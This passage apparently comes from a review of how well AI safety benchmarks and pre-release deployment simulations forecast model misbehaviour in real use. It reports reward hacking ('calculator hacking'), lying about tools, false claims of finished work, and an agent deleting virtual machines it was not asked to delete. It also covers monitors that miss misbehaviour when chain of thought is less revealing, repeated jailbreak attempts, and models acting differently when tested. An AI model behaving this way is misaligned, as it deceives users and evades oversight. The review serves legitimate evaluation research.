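| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |

Llama-3.1-8B, the small Meta model in the first row, ranks as the safest of the 18 models on one test and nearly the most dangerous on another. AgentHarm counts an attempt at a harmful task as safe if the model fails, which may make weak models look safer than they are. Wang and colleagues expected some disagreement because the benchmarks test different behaviours, and they do not regard it as proof that any benchmark is invalid. But a developer who switches benchmarks may pick a different model.

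The audit also found that correlations from a small sample of models can be misleading. The rank correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was +0.02 across 18 models, but −0.64 across the first seven, which had looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless conduct and declining harmful tasks. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even the 18-model result is unstable, since leaving out a single developer's models could move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

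One pair of tests did agree. The team gave the models a separate set of forbidden requests, using three published jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals). Across 19 models, safety on these requests correlated +0.72 with safety on AgentHarm (95% interval +0.17 to +0.97), after adjustment for two tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA. Two other models could not complete AgentHarm, and if both had scored as very safe on it, the interval would have included zero. The jailbreak test and AgentHarm both measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is good evidence that they capture something in common, though it isn't evidence of safety in general.

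The team also compared the benchmarks with success at customer-service tasks and with avoidance of blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. After the same adjustment, none of the three widely completed benchmarks had a statistically significant correlation with either measure. But for task success, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or larger, so it would probably have missed a moderate one. For the blackmail scenarios, its statistical power was only about 35%.

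The choice of scoring rule could reverse the apparent result for R-Judge. Across the 18 models, those that avoided blackmail and leaks more often tended to clear a larger share of harmless records (correlation +0.41) but catch a smaller share of unsafe ones (−0.46). Someone who picked the scoring rule after seeing these figures could report R-Judge as either a promising predictor or a misleading one. The team ran each model only once per benchmark, and it describes its analyses as exploratory because it planned the later stages after seeing earlier results.

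### Safetywashing and general ability

Concern that safety tests might really measure ability became prominent with *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which named the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

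| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated 0.68 with each other on average. A developer could therefore have raised its scores on the first three benchmarks just by training a larger model. On the last two, more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of tendencies may not, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it. A low correlation with capability is also not enough to make a benchmark good, because random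 scores would have a low correlation too.

Desai and colleagues later found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability tests than with one another. The correlation with ability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so refusal scores reflect general caution as well as good judgement.

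One case is BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

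The measured correlation between ability and safety also changes with the models in the sample. In the July audit of 21 models, scores on the two knowledge tests correlated −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, which suggested that more knowledgeable models behaved worse. The correlation was −0.16 across 40 models after the team added newer and more varied ones, but the samples are too small to establish that the underlying relation changed. Safety also varied by developer. After adjustment for knowledge, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in rank on the blackmail scenarios and over half on the jailbreak test. The behaviour of a developer's earlier models might therefore help predict how a new one will behave, though this comparison covers only seven developers.

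A behaviour test can correlate with ability and still be useful for forecasting. A more capable agent may well delete fewer files by accident, so an accurate test of this would give capable models better scores. But such a test adds little for a customer who already has the ability scores, whereas an integrity test in hiring adds information that ability scores don't provide.

### Comparing scores with behaviour in use

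People who design benchmarks seldom check them against real use. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences, most of them tests of ability. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether a difference in scores was due to chance. The review covers papers up to 2024, and practice may have improved since.

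Yu and colleagues identified further weaknesses in a review of 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 143 test only single exchanges, so they cannot show whether a model gives way after prolonged persuasion or goes wrong late in a long task. The review also found that 186 use fixed sets of test data and only 72 specify which risks they leave out.

For ability, there is some evidence from ordinary users. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built a capability scale from benchmark scores and compared it with LMArena, a site where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The rank correlation across 69 models had a magnitude of 0.70, though the paper notes that almost any competent measure of capability would pass such a check. There is no equivalent for safety, because users can see which answer they like but may never learn that an agent leaked their data. Wang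 and colleagues state that none of their outside measures estimates harm in deployment. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) likewise separates whether a benchmark exists from how useful it is as evidence about deployment.

### From failure rates to numbers of failures

The weighting by base rate that Yu and colleagues applied to Claude 3 Haiku can also reverse a comparison between two models. Their formula is:

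estimated occurrence = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence of the request in real use

Suppose two models each handle a million conversations. In this invented example, 100 of the conversations contain a rare request, such as one for help making a poison, and 20,000 contain a common one, such as one for abusive messages.

| Request | Number per million | Model A's failures | Model B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
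| Rare | 100 | 20% = 20 | 1% = 1 |
| Common | 20,000 | 1% = 200 | 5% = 1,000 |
| Both | 20,100 | 220 | 1,001 |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of each type of request, model A fails 10.5% of the time and model B only 3%, so B looks much safer. In use, where one type is rare, B fails about four and a half times as often as A. If all failures were equally bad, A would do far less harm, even though it fails 20 times as often as B on the rare type.

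But failures are rarely equally harmful. If each failure on the rare request does *s* times as much harm as a failure on the common one, A's total harm is 20*s* + 200 and B's is *s* + 1,000. These are equal when *s* is about 42, so B is the safer choice if helping a poisoner is more than about 42 times as harmful as writing an abusive message.

The formula also assumes that the test requests are as difficult as those in real use, and that prevalence stays the same whatever the model does. The second assumption is doubtful for deliberate misuse. If word spreads that A helps with poisons, people who want that help will move to A, and such requests will become more common.

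Yu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt that resulted in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for Sol, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The burden estimate would help a regulator decide where to look first, though a parent choosing between the two models would care more about the failure rate. The estimate relies on rough assumptions about usage, and nobody has compared it with observed harm.

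### One attempt and many

Most scores also describe a single attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how much scores change when models get several tries or must be right every time. The benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and could solve every family when given four tries. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The weakest model's score fell from about 99% with retries to 19% on this stricter test.

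The test measures correct answers rather than safe conduct. Its failure rates would also overstate failure on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But the same arithmetic applies to refusals. If a model refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 35 times has about an even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the actual chance could be higher or lower. A benchmark that runs each prompt once cannot distinguish a model that occasionally answers each dangerous request from one that always answers a few of them.

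### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks still have practical advantages that more realistic trials often lack, including low cost. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips for their whole study, which covered nearly 3,000 combinations of model and benchmark. They released the results, so the designer of a new benchmark can cheaply run it on some of the same models to see what it correlates with.

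Outsiders can also run and check benchmarks. The five people who carried out the July audit list themselves as independent researchers and reached the models through the same kind of paid interface that customers use. They were able to find the flaw in R-Judge's headline measure because its records and scoring code are public. Outsiders usually cannot repeat a developer's test on private conversations. However, developers can train on public questions, and models may recognise a familiar test.

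Benchmarks also allow a fair comparison of models under fixed conditions. Two developers may use different tests for deception in their system cards, but anyone can give both models the same prompts and scorer. That is enough to spot a model with no working safeguards, or an update that has made a model more willing to help with fraud. Error rates on deliberately difficult prompts can serve as a baseline for judging more expensive methods of forecasting behaviour after release.

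## Forecasts checked against behaviour after release

The most direct way to check whether a test predicts behaviour in use is to record a forecast before release, then count how often the behaviour occurs afterwards. OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from a deployment simulation with the released models' behaviour, and with forecasts from two methods that need fewer resources. When a behaviour's rate changed a lot, the simulation usually predicted correctly whether it would rise or fall. But its forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates were no better overall than assuming the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

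### How the simulation works

The new model gets conversations that users have already had with the old one. Suppose a user asked ChatGPT three questions and the old model answered each of them. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to the third question, deletes the third answer and has the unreleased model write its own. The full procedure has five steps:

1. The team draws a uniform random sample of user messages from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to that message.
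2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a setting that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the instructions for the automated graders. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders score real replies from the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

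Freezing the graders prevents the team from redefining a behaviour after seeing the outcome. Williams and colleagues write *r*(X → Y) for the rate of a behaviour when model X answers conversations that users began with model Y, and *r*(X) for model X's rate after release. For GPT-5.4, they used *r*(5.4 → 5.2) to forecast *r*(5.4).

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how a user would have responded to the new model's answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. Unlike most tests, the replayed conversations look much like ordinary use to a model.

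Three of the researchers had already used production conversations to anticipate misbehaviour, and reported that work in a December 2025 post, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. The 2026 study uses slightly refined versions of its misalignment categories.

### Conversations and categories

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

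The team tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment, sexual material and help with violence. The other nine, the misalignment categories, mostly concern honesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task. One of the nine, reasoning aloud about being in an evaluation, is not really misbehaviour. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply, and for the misalignment categories it could also read the tested model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering.

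These behaviours are uncommon. The most frequent in GPT-5.4's traffic was presenting something as true after indicating in the chain of thought that it was not. This occurred 322 times per 100,000 replies, or about once in 310. Disallowed extremist content appeared in about one reply in 22,000.

The sample included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, the coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. It also excluded all traffic from companies that build their own products on the models, so a bank that runs its customer service on GPT-5.4 would learn little from these rates.

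### The two cheaper forecasts

One rival forecast comes from Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI reports in its system cards. The prompts are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so they are far harder than ordinary traffic. They cover nine of the 11 content categories and none of the misalignment categories.

To turn a failure rate on hard prompts into a forecast for real use, the team fitted a line for each category:

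log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*

Here *x* is a model's failure rate on the hard prompts and *q* is its failure rate in real use. The line was fitted to three earlier models, which is very few for estimating two coefficients. On extremism, none of the three had failed any of the hard prompts, so the fit had almost no information. It forecast a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 4.6. In such cases, the simulation's advantage over the hard prompts came as much from the poor conversion formula as from the prompts themselves.

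The other rival forecast is that every behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. Making this forecast requires no testing of the new model.

### Rising or falling

The study made forecasts for three releases. Among the content categories covered by both methods, there were 13 cases in which the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all the tracked categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes of at least that size.

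Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts were ties on extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed any prompt. Without those ties, the hard prompts gave the right prediction in seven of ten cases and the simulation in nine. The simulation still did better, but by a smaller margin than when the ties are counted. A large sample of ordinary conversations can sometimes show that a behaviour is getting worse even when every model gets a perfect score on a test of it.

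For smaller changes, the simulation did no better than the hard prompts. In the other 14 cases in the same comparison, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in eight and the hard prompts in nine. Guessing would be right in about seven. Many of these changes were so small that their direction hardly mattered.

### Forecasting the rates

It is harder to forecast how often a model will show a behaviour than whether the behaviour will become more or less common. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times that size.

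Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates, over 60 combinations of category and release. On a log scale, a forecast of 2 for a true rate of 1 is as large an error as a forecast of 200 for a true rate of 100. Some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that roughly separates the common ones from the rare ones will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

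The table gives some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of simulation | Error of previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
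| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The strongest evidence for the method is its forecast for lying about tools. This behaviour became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the forecast was within 5% of the observed rate. Anyone relying on GPT-5.2's record would have expected no change. The method failed on fabricated facts, where the rate was forecast to fall by half but rose.

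For the formal comparison, the team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If *p* is the forecast rate and *q* the observed rate, the score per reply is:

−[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Lower scores are better, and forecasting the true rate gives the lowest score on average. The formula gives most weight to common behaviours. On extremism, the simulation's error was 3.5, compared with about 5 for the previous rate, but this advantage affected the score less than a seventieth as much as the simulation's disadvantage on fabricated facts.

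The simulation scored better than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The *p*-value was 0.66, which means that if neither method were better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. The average depended heavily on a few categories. The simulation would have come out ahead if the fabricated facts category were excluded, but still slightly behind if calculator hacking were excluded instead.

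### What OpenAI registered in advance

The OpenAI team publicly registered its forecasts and the statistical tests it would use, so that it could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. It first did so on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release it made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 it registered revised forecasts, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

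After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes. They had calculated the hard-prompt forecasts incorrectly, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes made the simulation look better than it was. They report the results at each stage.

| Forecasts | Better than previous rate | *p* | Better than hard prompts | *p* |
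|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The simulation did not significantly beat the previous rate at any stage. Its advantage over the hard prompts is more convincing, but the researchers do not treat the final *p*-value of 0.047 as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The only forecasts OpenAI made before release did not significantly beat the previous rate or the hard prompts, although a test on nine categories could easily miss a real advantage.

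### Calculator hacking

*Calculator hacking* is a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. It does little direct damage, but a user who thinks the model looked something up may trust the answer too much.

The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the problem roughly tripled when the forecast was for a large drop. A team that trusted the forecast could have stopped working on the problem. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

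Calculator hacking is also the study's main evidence that the audit can find new kinds of failure. When the team simulated GPT-5.1's release using GPT-5 conversations, the audit found calculator hacking, although GPT-5 had not done it in those conversations. OpenAI would have known about it before release if it had run the audit at the time. But the team already knew what GPT-5.1 did, and calculator hacking was relatively easy to find because it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the series. It was also the only significant new misalignment that the team knew of in this traffic, so the audit's record of finding new failures consists of one case.

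For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of 700,000 real conversations found none. They assumed that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour is nearly certain to appear that often if its expected count is about 20, and 20 in 700,000 is about 0.003%. This threshold is nearly seven times as high as the 3/*n* rule would give, because that rule applies when a single case is enough for detection. If a subtle behaviour can appear 50 times without being detected, the true threshold is even higher.

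### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because people ask the new model different things. The researchers separated the two by having GPT-5.4 also replay conversations from its own release. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

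In the first factor, the model and the simulated setting are the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the conversations come from the same release and only the setting differs. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, the errors partly cancel.

The setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect imitation of the real product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the setting must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software than the software that serves ChatGPT users, and they have since changed this. Calculator hacking involves the browser, so it would plausibly be sensitive to such differences.

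The mix of conversations also matters, and it changes from week to week. For a typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also adjusted its standing instructions during these periods, so users were not the only cause of the variation. The study used conversations from a long period, and the researchers now think using only the latest ones might have worked better. A forecast that is accurate in the first month could be out of date by the third, even if the model stays the same.

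### Why the previous model's record is hard to beat

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from the same developer, serve the same users and follow similar policies. They misbehaved at similar rates in many categories, where a forecast of no change is hard to improve on. The earlier model's rate also comes from real use, so it contains no error from imitating that use imperfectly. Similarly, in the hiring research, supermarket cashiers' speed at the till in one week predicted their speed in another very well.

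The simulation's forecast was closer than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the nine more stable categories. The researchers point out that it did better where it mattered more. However, nobody knows before release which rates will change. Choosing the categories that changed also favours any rival method, because a forecast of no change is by definition off by at least a factor of 1.5 in each of them.

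A forecaster who compared the simulated rates with GPT-5.2's observed rates would have expected eight of the 20 behaviours to rise or fall by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of the eight moved in the expected direction, while harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking moved in the opposite direction.

Part of the problem is that this comparison sets a simulated rate for one model against a real rate for another. A forecaster can instead simulate both models and apply the predicted change to the old model's real rate:

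forecast = *r*(5.2) × *r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.2 → 5.2)

If the simulated setting halves the rate for both models, the error cancels. The study's tables give simulated rates for the old and new models in the nine content categories that the hard prompts cover. The formula's average (geometric mean) error on those figures is about 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the simulation alone and 1.6 for the previous rate alone. This suggests that combining the previous rate with the simulation predicts better than using either alone, but the advantage could be chance, since the calculation was made in hindsight on nine categories.

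The previous record also has limits that the statistics do not show. It cannot predict a behaviour that no earlier model had, such as calculator hacking when GPT-5.1 came out. It is of little use for a developer's first model or for a new kind of product. Outsiders usually cannot see it, because developers rarely publish how often their models misbehave in use. If they did, customers would have a good first estimate for the next model without further testing.

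### Coding agents and their tools

A chatbot's reply is mostly text, but a coding agent may take hundreds of actions that read or change files, run programs or contact other computers. To replay its work faithfully, a developer needs the files as they were when the agent started. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk causing the harm that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore had a second language model imitate the tools. When the agent runs a command, this model writes the result that the command would probably have produced. Williams and colleagues tested the approach on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees. They gave the imitating model four kinds of help:

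- the record of the original task, including errors such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run some commands
- a searchable collection of past commands and their results
- access to network services that allowed reading but not writing

Reproducing the errors matters because models often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. If the imitation were perfect, GPT-5.4 would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no extra help, and 49.5% when that model had all four kinds. But the imitating model was also GPT-5.4, and the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the imitator and the judge, so another judge might detect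 differences that this one missed.

As a further check, GPT-5.4 replayed tasks it had done itself. It misbehaved about as often in the simulation as it had in reality, roughly within the margin of error. This shows the simulated tools were realistic enough for a model whose real actions were on record. When a new model approaches a task very differently, the original record is less useful, and the model imitating the tools has to invent more.

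### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now publishes forecasts of this kind at release. In the GPT-5.5 card, it used conversations with GPT-5.4 to estimate rates of disallowed content, as it had done for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes a forecast that graders would find a breach of the harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from Sol, the flagship model.

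So far, forecasts have been published more reliably than they have been checked. OpenAI writes in the GPT-5.6 card that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. It says it will prioritize making such checks possible in future. The changes probably improved the method, but they also removed a chance to learn how accurate the published figures were. A developer could avoid this by keeping the old graders and running them again after release.

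For Sol, OpenAI compared simulated rates with simulated rates for GPT-5.5, which cancels errors shared by both simulations. It forecast about the same overall amount of disallowed content as with GPT-5.5, but 40% more disallowed sexual content (0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%), about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health, and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. OpenAI called a change significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many categories. At that threshold, about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to change.

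The card also measures the simulated setting's error by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. These figures exclude errors from changes in the mix of conversations, so they are a best case for the forecasts.

OpenAI also made a rough check of its forecasts for coding agents. It simulated employees' tasks and predicted from the results that Sol would more often do things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When employees began using Sol, OpenAI's monitoring found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user asked Sol to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol could not find them and deleted three others without asking, which may have destroyed unsaved work. The agreement between forecast and monitoring is encouraging, but some of the simulated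 tasks came from employees' use of an earlier version of Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on the previous model's traffic.

The simulated tools were also less convincing this time. With Sol as the judge, they passed for the real ones in 42% of comparisons, down from 49.5% previously. A stronger judge may explain some of the drop.

In the later simulation where GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many serious flags as Sol, the monitor flagged behaviour by reading the model's chain of thought. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, so some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour going undetected. Astra also did better in tests that scored what the model did, such as the one with the forbidden hacking target, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

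### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. In 2023 and 2024, people received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed in return to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real use.

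When the models replayed WildChat conversations, which were two to three years old, the forecasts had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would show less of a given behaviour in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for data this old, but a buyer who chose between two models on this basis would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

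Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. For each behaviour, they ranked the models by their WildChat rate and by their rate in real use, and the average rank correlation was 0.57. Few other figures show how well a test available to outsiders ranks models by their behaviour after release, but this one is based on very few models, all from one developer. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the rate seen in use, although the original conversations were with much older models.

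Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average forecast error on the misalignment categories of the GPT-5 models rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest increase for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. A grader given only a confident answer can hardly detect that the model is hiding doubts.

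WildChat was much less useful for predicting behaviour connected with tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll identify six such categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, and report errors about 37 times as large as in the others. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they give for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. They may have averaged differently, or a few rates close to zero may have inflated the ratio. Their statistical score, which works better for rates near zero, was also significantly worse for the six categories, so WildChat does seem to predict them less well, though how much less is unclear.

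The weakness is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. The rates used for comparison came from ChatGPT, where long tasks with tools are much less common than in Codex, so the results don't show that WildChat can predict how a coding agent behaves.

### Agreement with Anthropic's audits

Public conversations also allow comparisons between developers. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They did not give it a list of categories, because the companies have different rules about what a model may say.

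They compared the resulting ranking with scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for alignment audits. In a Petri audit, a language model generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct, such as deceiving a user or undermining human oversight. For the eleven models in both sets of results, the rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. By comparison, the four agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined had hardly agreed.

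Surprisingly, models rank in almost the same order whether they are tested on short, ordinary and often trivial conversations or on elaborate attempts to provoke misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations without choosing between them. One is that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also governs a model's conduct when the stakes are high. If so, cheap tests on everyday chat could provide a warning of serious danger.

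The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall scores depend heavily on ordinary failures, such as giving in too easily, stating falsehoods or following instructions badly. The two methods would then agree because both measure general quality, and we could learn little from either ranking about rare, deliberate misconduct. Comparing WildChat results with Petri's separate scores for deception or sabotage, rather than the overall score, would help decide between the explanations.

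A third possibility is that the agreement partly reflects the models' ages. Scores follow a similar trend over time in both sets of results, so a sample that mixes old and new models will produce a high rank correlation even if the two methods disagree about models released in the same month. Customers usually have to choose between models released that close together.

The judge was also an OpenAI model, and it scored OpenAI's models alongside competitors'. Replacing it with the older o3 hardly changed the order of the 15 models, but o3 is also from OpenAI and may have similar biases. The researchers had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates. The comparison includes no data on how the other companies' models behaved after release, so it shows that two tests agree but not whether either predicts behaviour in use.

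### What a good forecast can miss

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides their mistakes. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts, both rates will be half what they should be, and the comparison won't reveal the error. OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier system cards, although it describes the one for fabricated facts as less precise. The study tests how well OpenAI can predict what its graders will flag, which matches harm to users only as far as the graders can detect that harm.

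This problem could grow if future models reason less openly, because several of the graders rely on a model's chain of thought for evidence that the model knew a statement was false. The measured rate of deception could then fall both in the simulation and in real use while the actual rate rose. The forecast would match the measured rate but mislead readers about the actual one.

Simulations can also miss failures because they are rare. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in a thousand concerns hacking, and a model does something dangerous in one in a thousand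 of those and never elsewhere. A uniform sample of a million conversations would contain about one case. A sample of 100,000 hacking conversations would contain about 100, and multiplying the failure rate in that sample by hacking's share of all traffic would give the overall rate of one in a million.

Replaying past conversations to predict a new model's behaviour works only if the developer knows which conversations are risky and already has enough of them. If the new model can do something that no earlier model could, such as running a business account for a month, users of the old model will not have asked for it, so there will be no conversations to replay.

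## Experiments on whether models behave differently when tested

Deployment simulations have an advantage over most safety tests because they use conversations that really happened. A conventional test often looks like a test, and a model that recognises it may behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the problem, argues that this undermines conclusions drawn from evaluations unless testers address it.

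Evaluation awareness involves three separate questions: whether a model can distinguish a test from real use, whether its output mentions the distinction, and whether it behaves differently as a result. Of these, only a difference in behavior makes a forecast based on test results wrong.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose a model takes a share *a* of cases to be tests. It misbehaves at rate *m*₁ in those cases and at rate *m*₀ in the others, so its overall rate is *am*₁ + (1 − *a*)*m*₀. Write *a*ₜ for the share in tests and *a*ᵤ for the share in use. If *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the same in both places, then:

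rate in tests − rate in use = (*a*ₜ − *a*ᵤ)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

The gap between misbehavior rates in tests and in real use disappears if the model behaves the same whether or not it classifies a conversation as a test, or if it classifies the same share of conversations as tests in both settings. Suppose instead that it classifies 99% of tests and 5% of real conversations as tests, and misbehaves in 0.5% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 2% of the others. Testers would then see misbehavior in about 0.5% of conversations and users in about 1.9%, which is about 3.7 times the rate in tests.

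### Whether a model can tell

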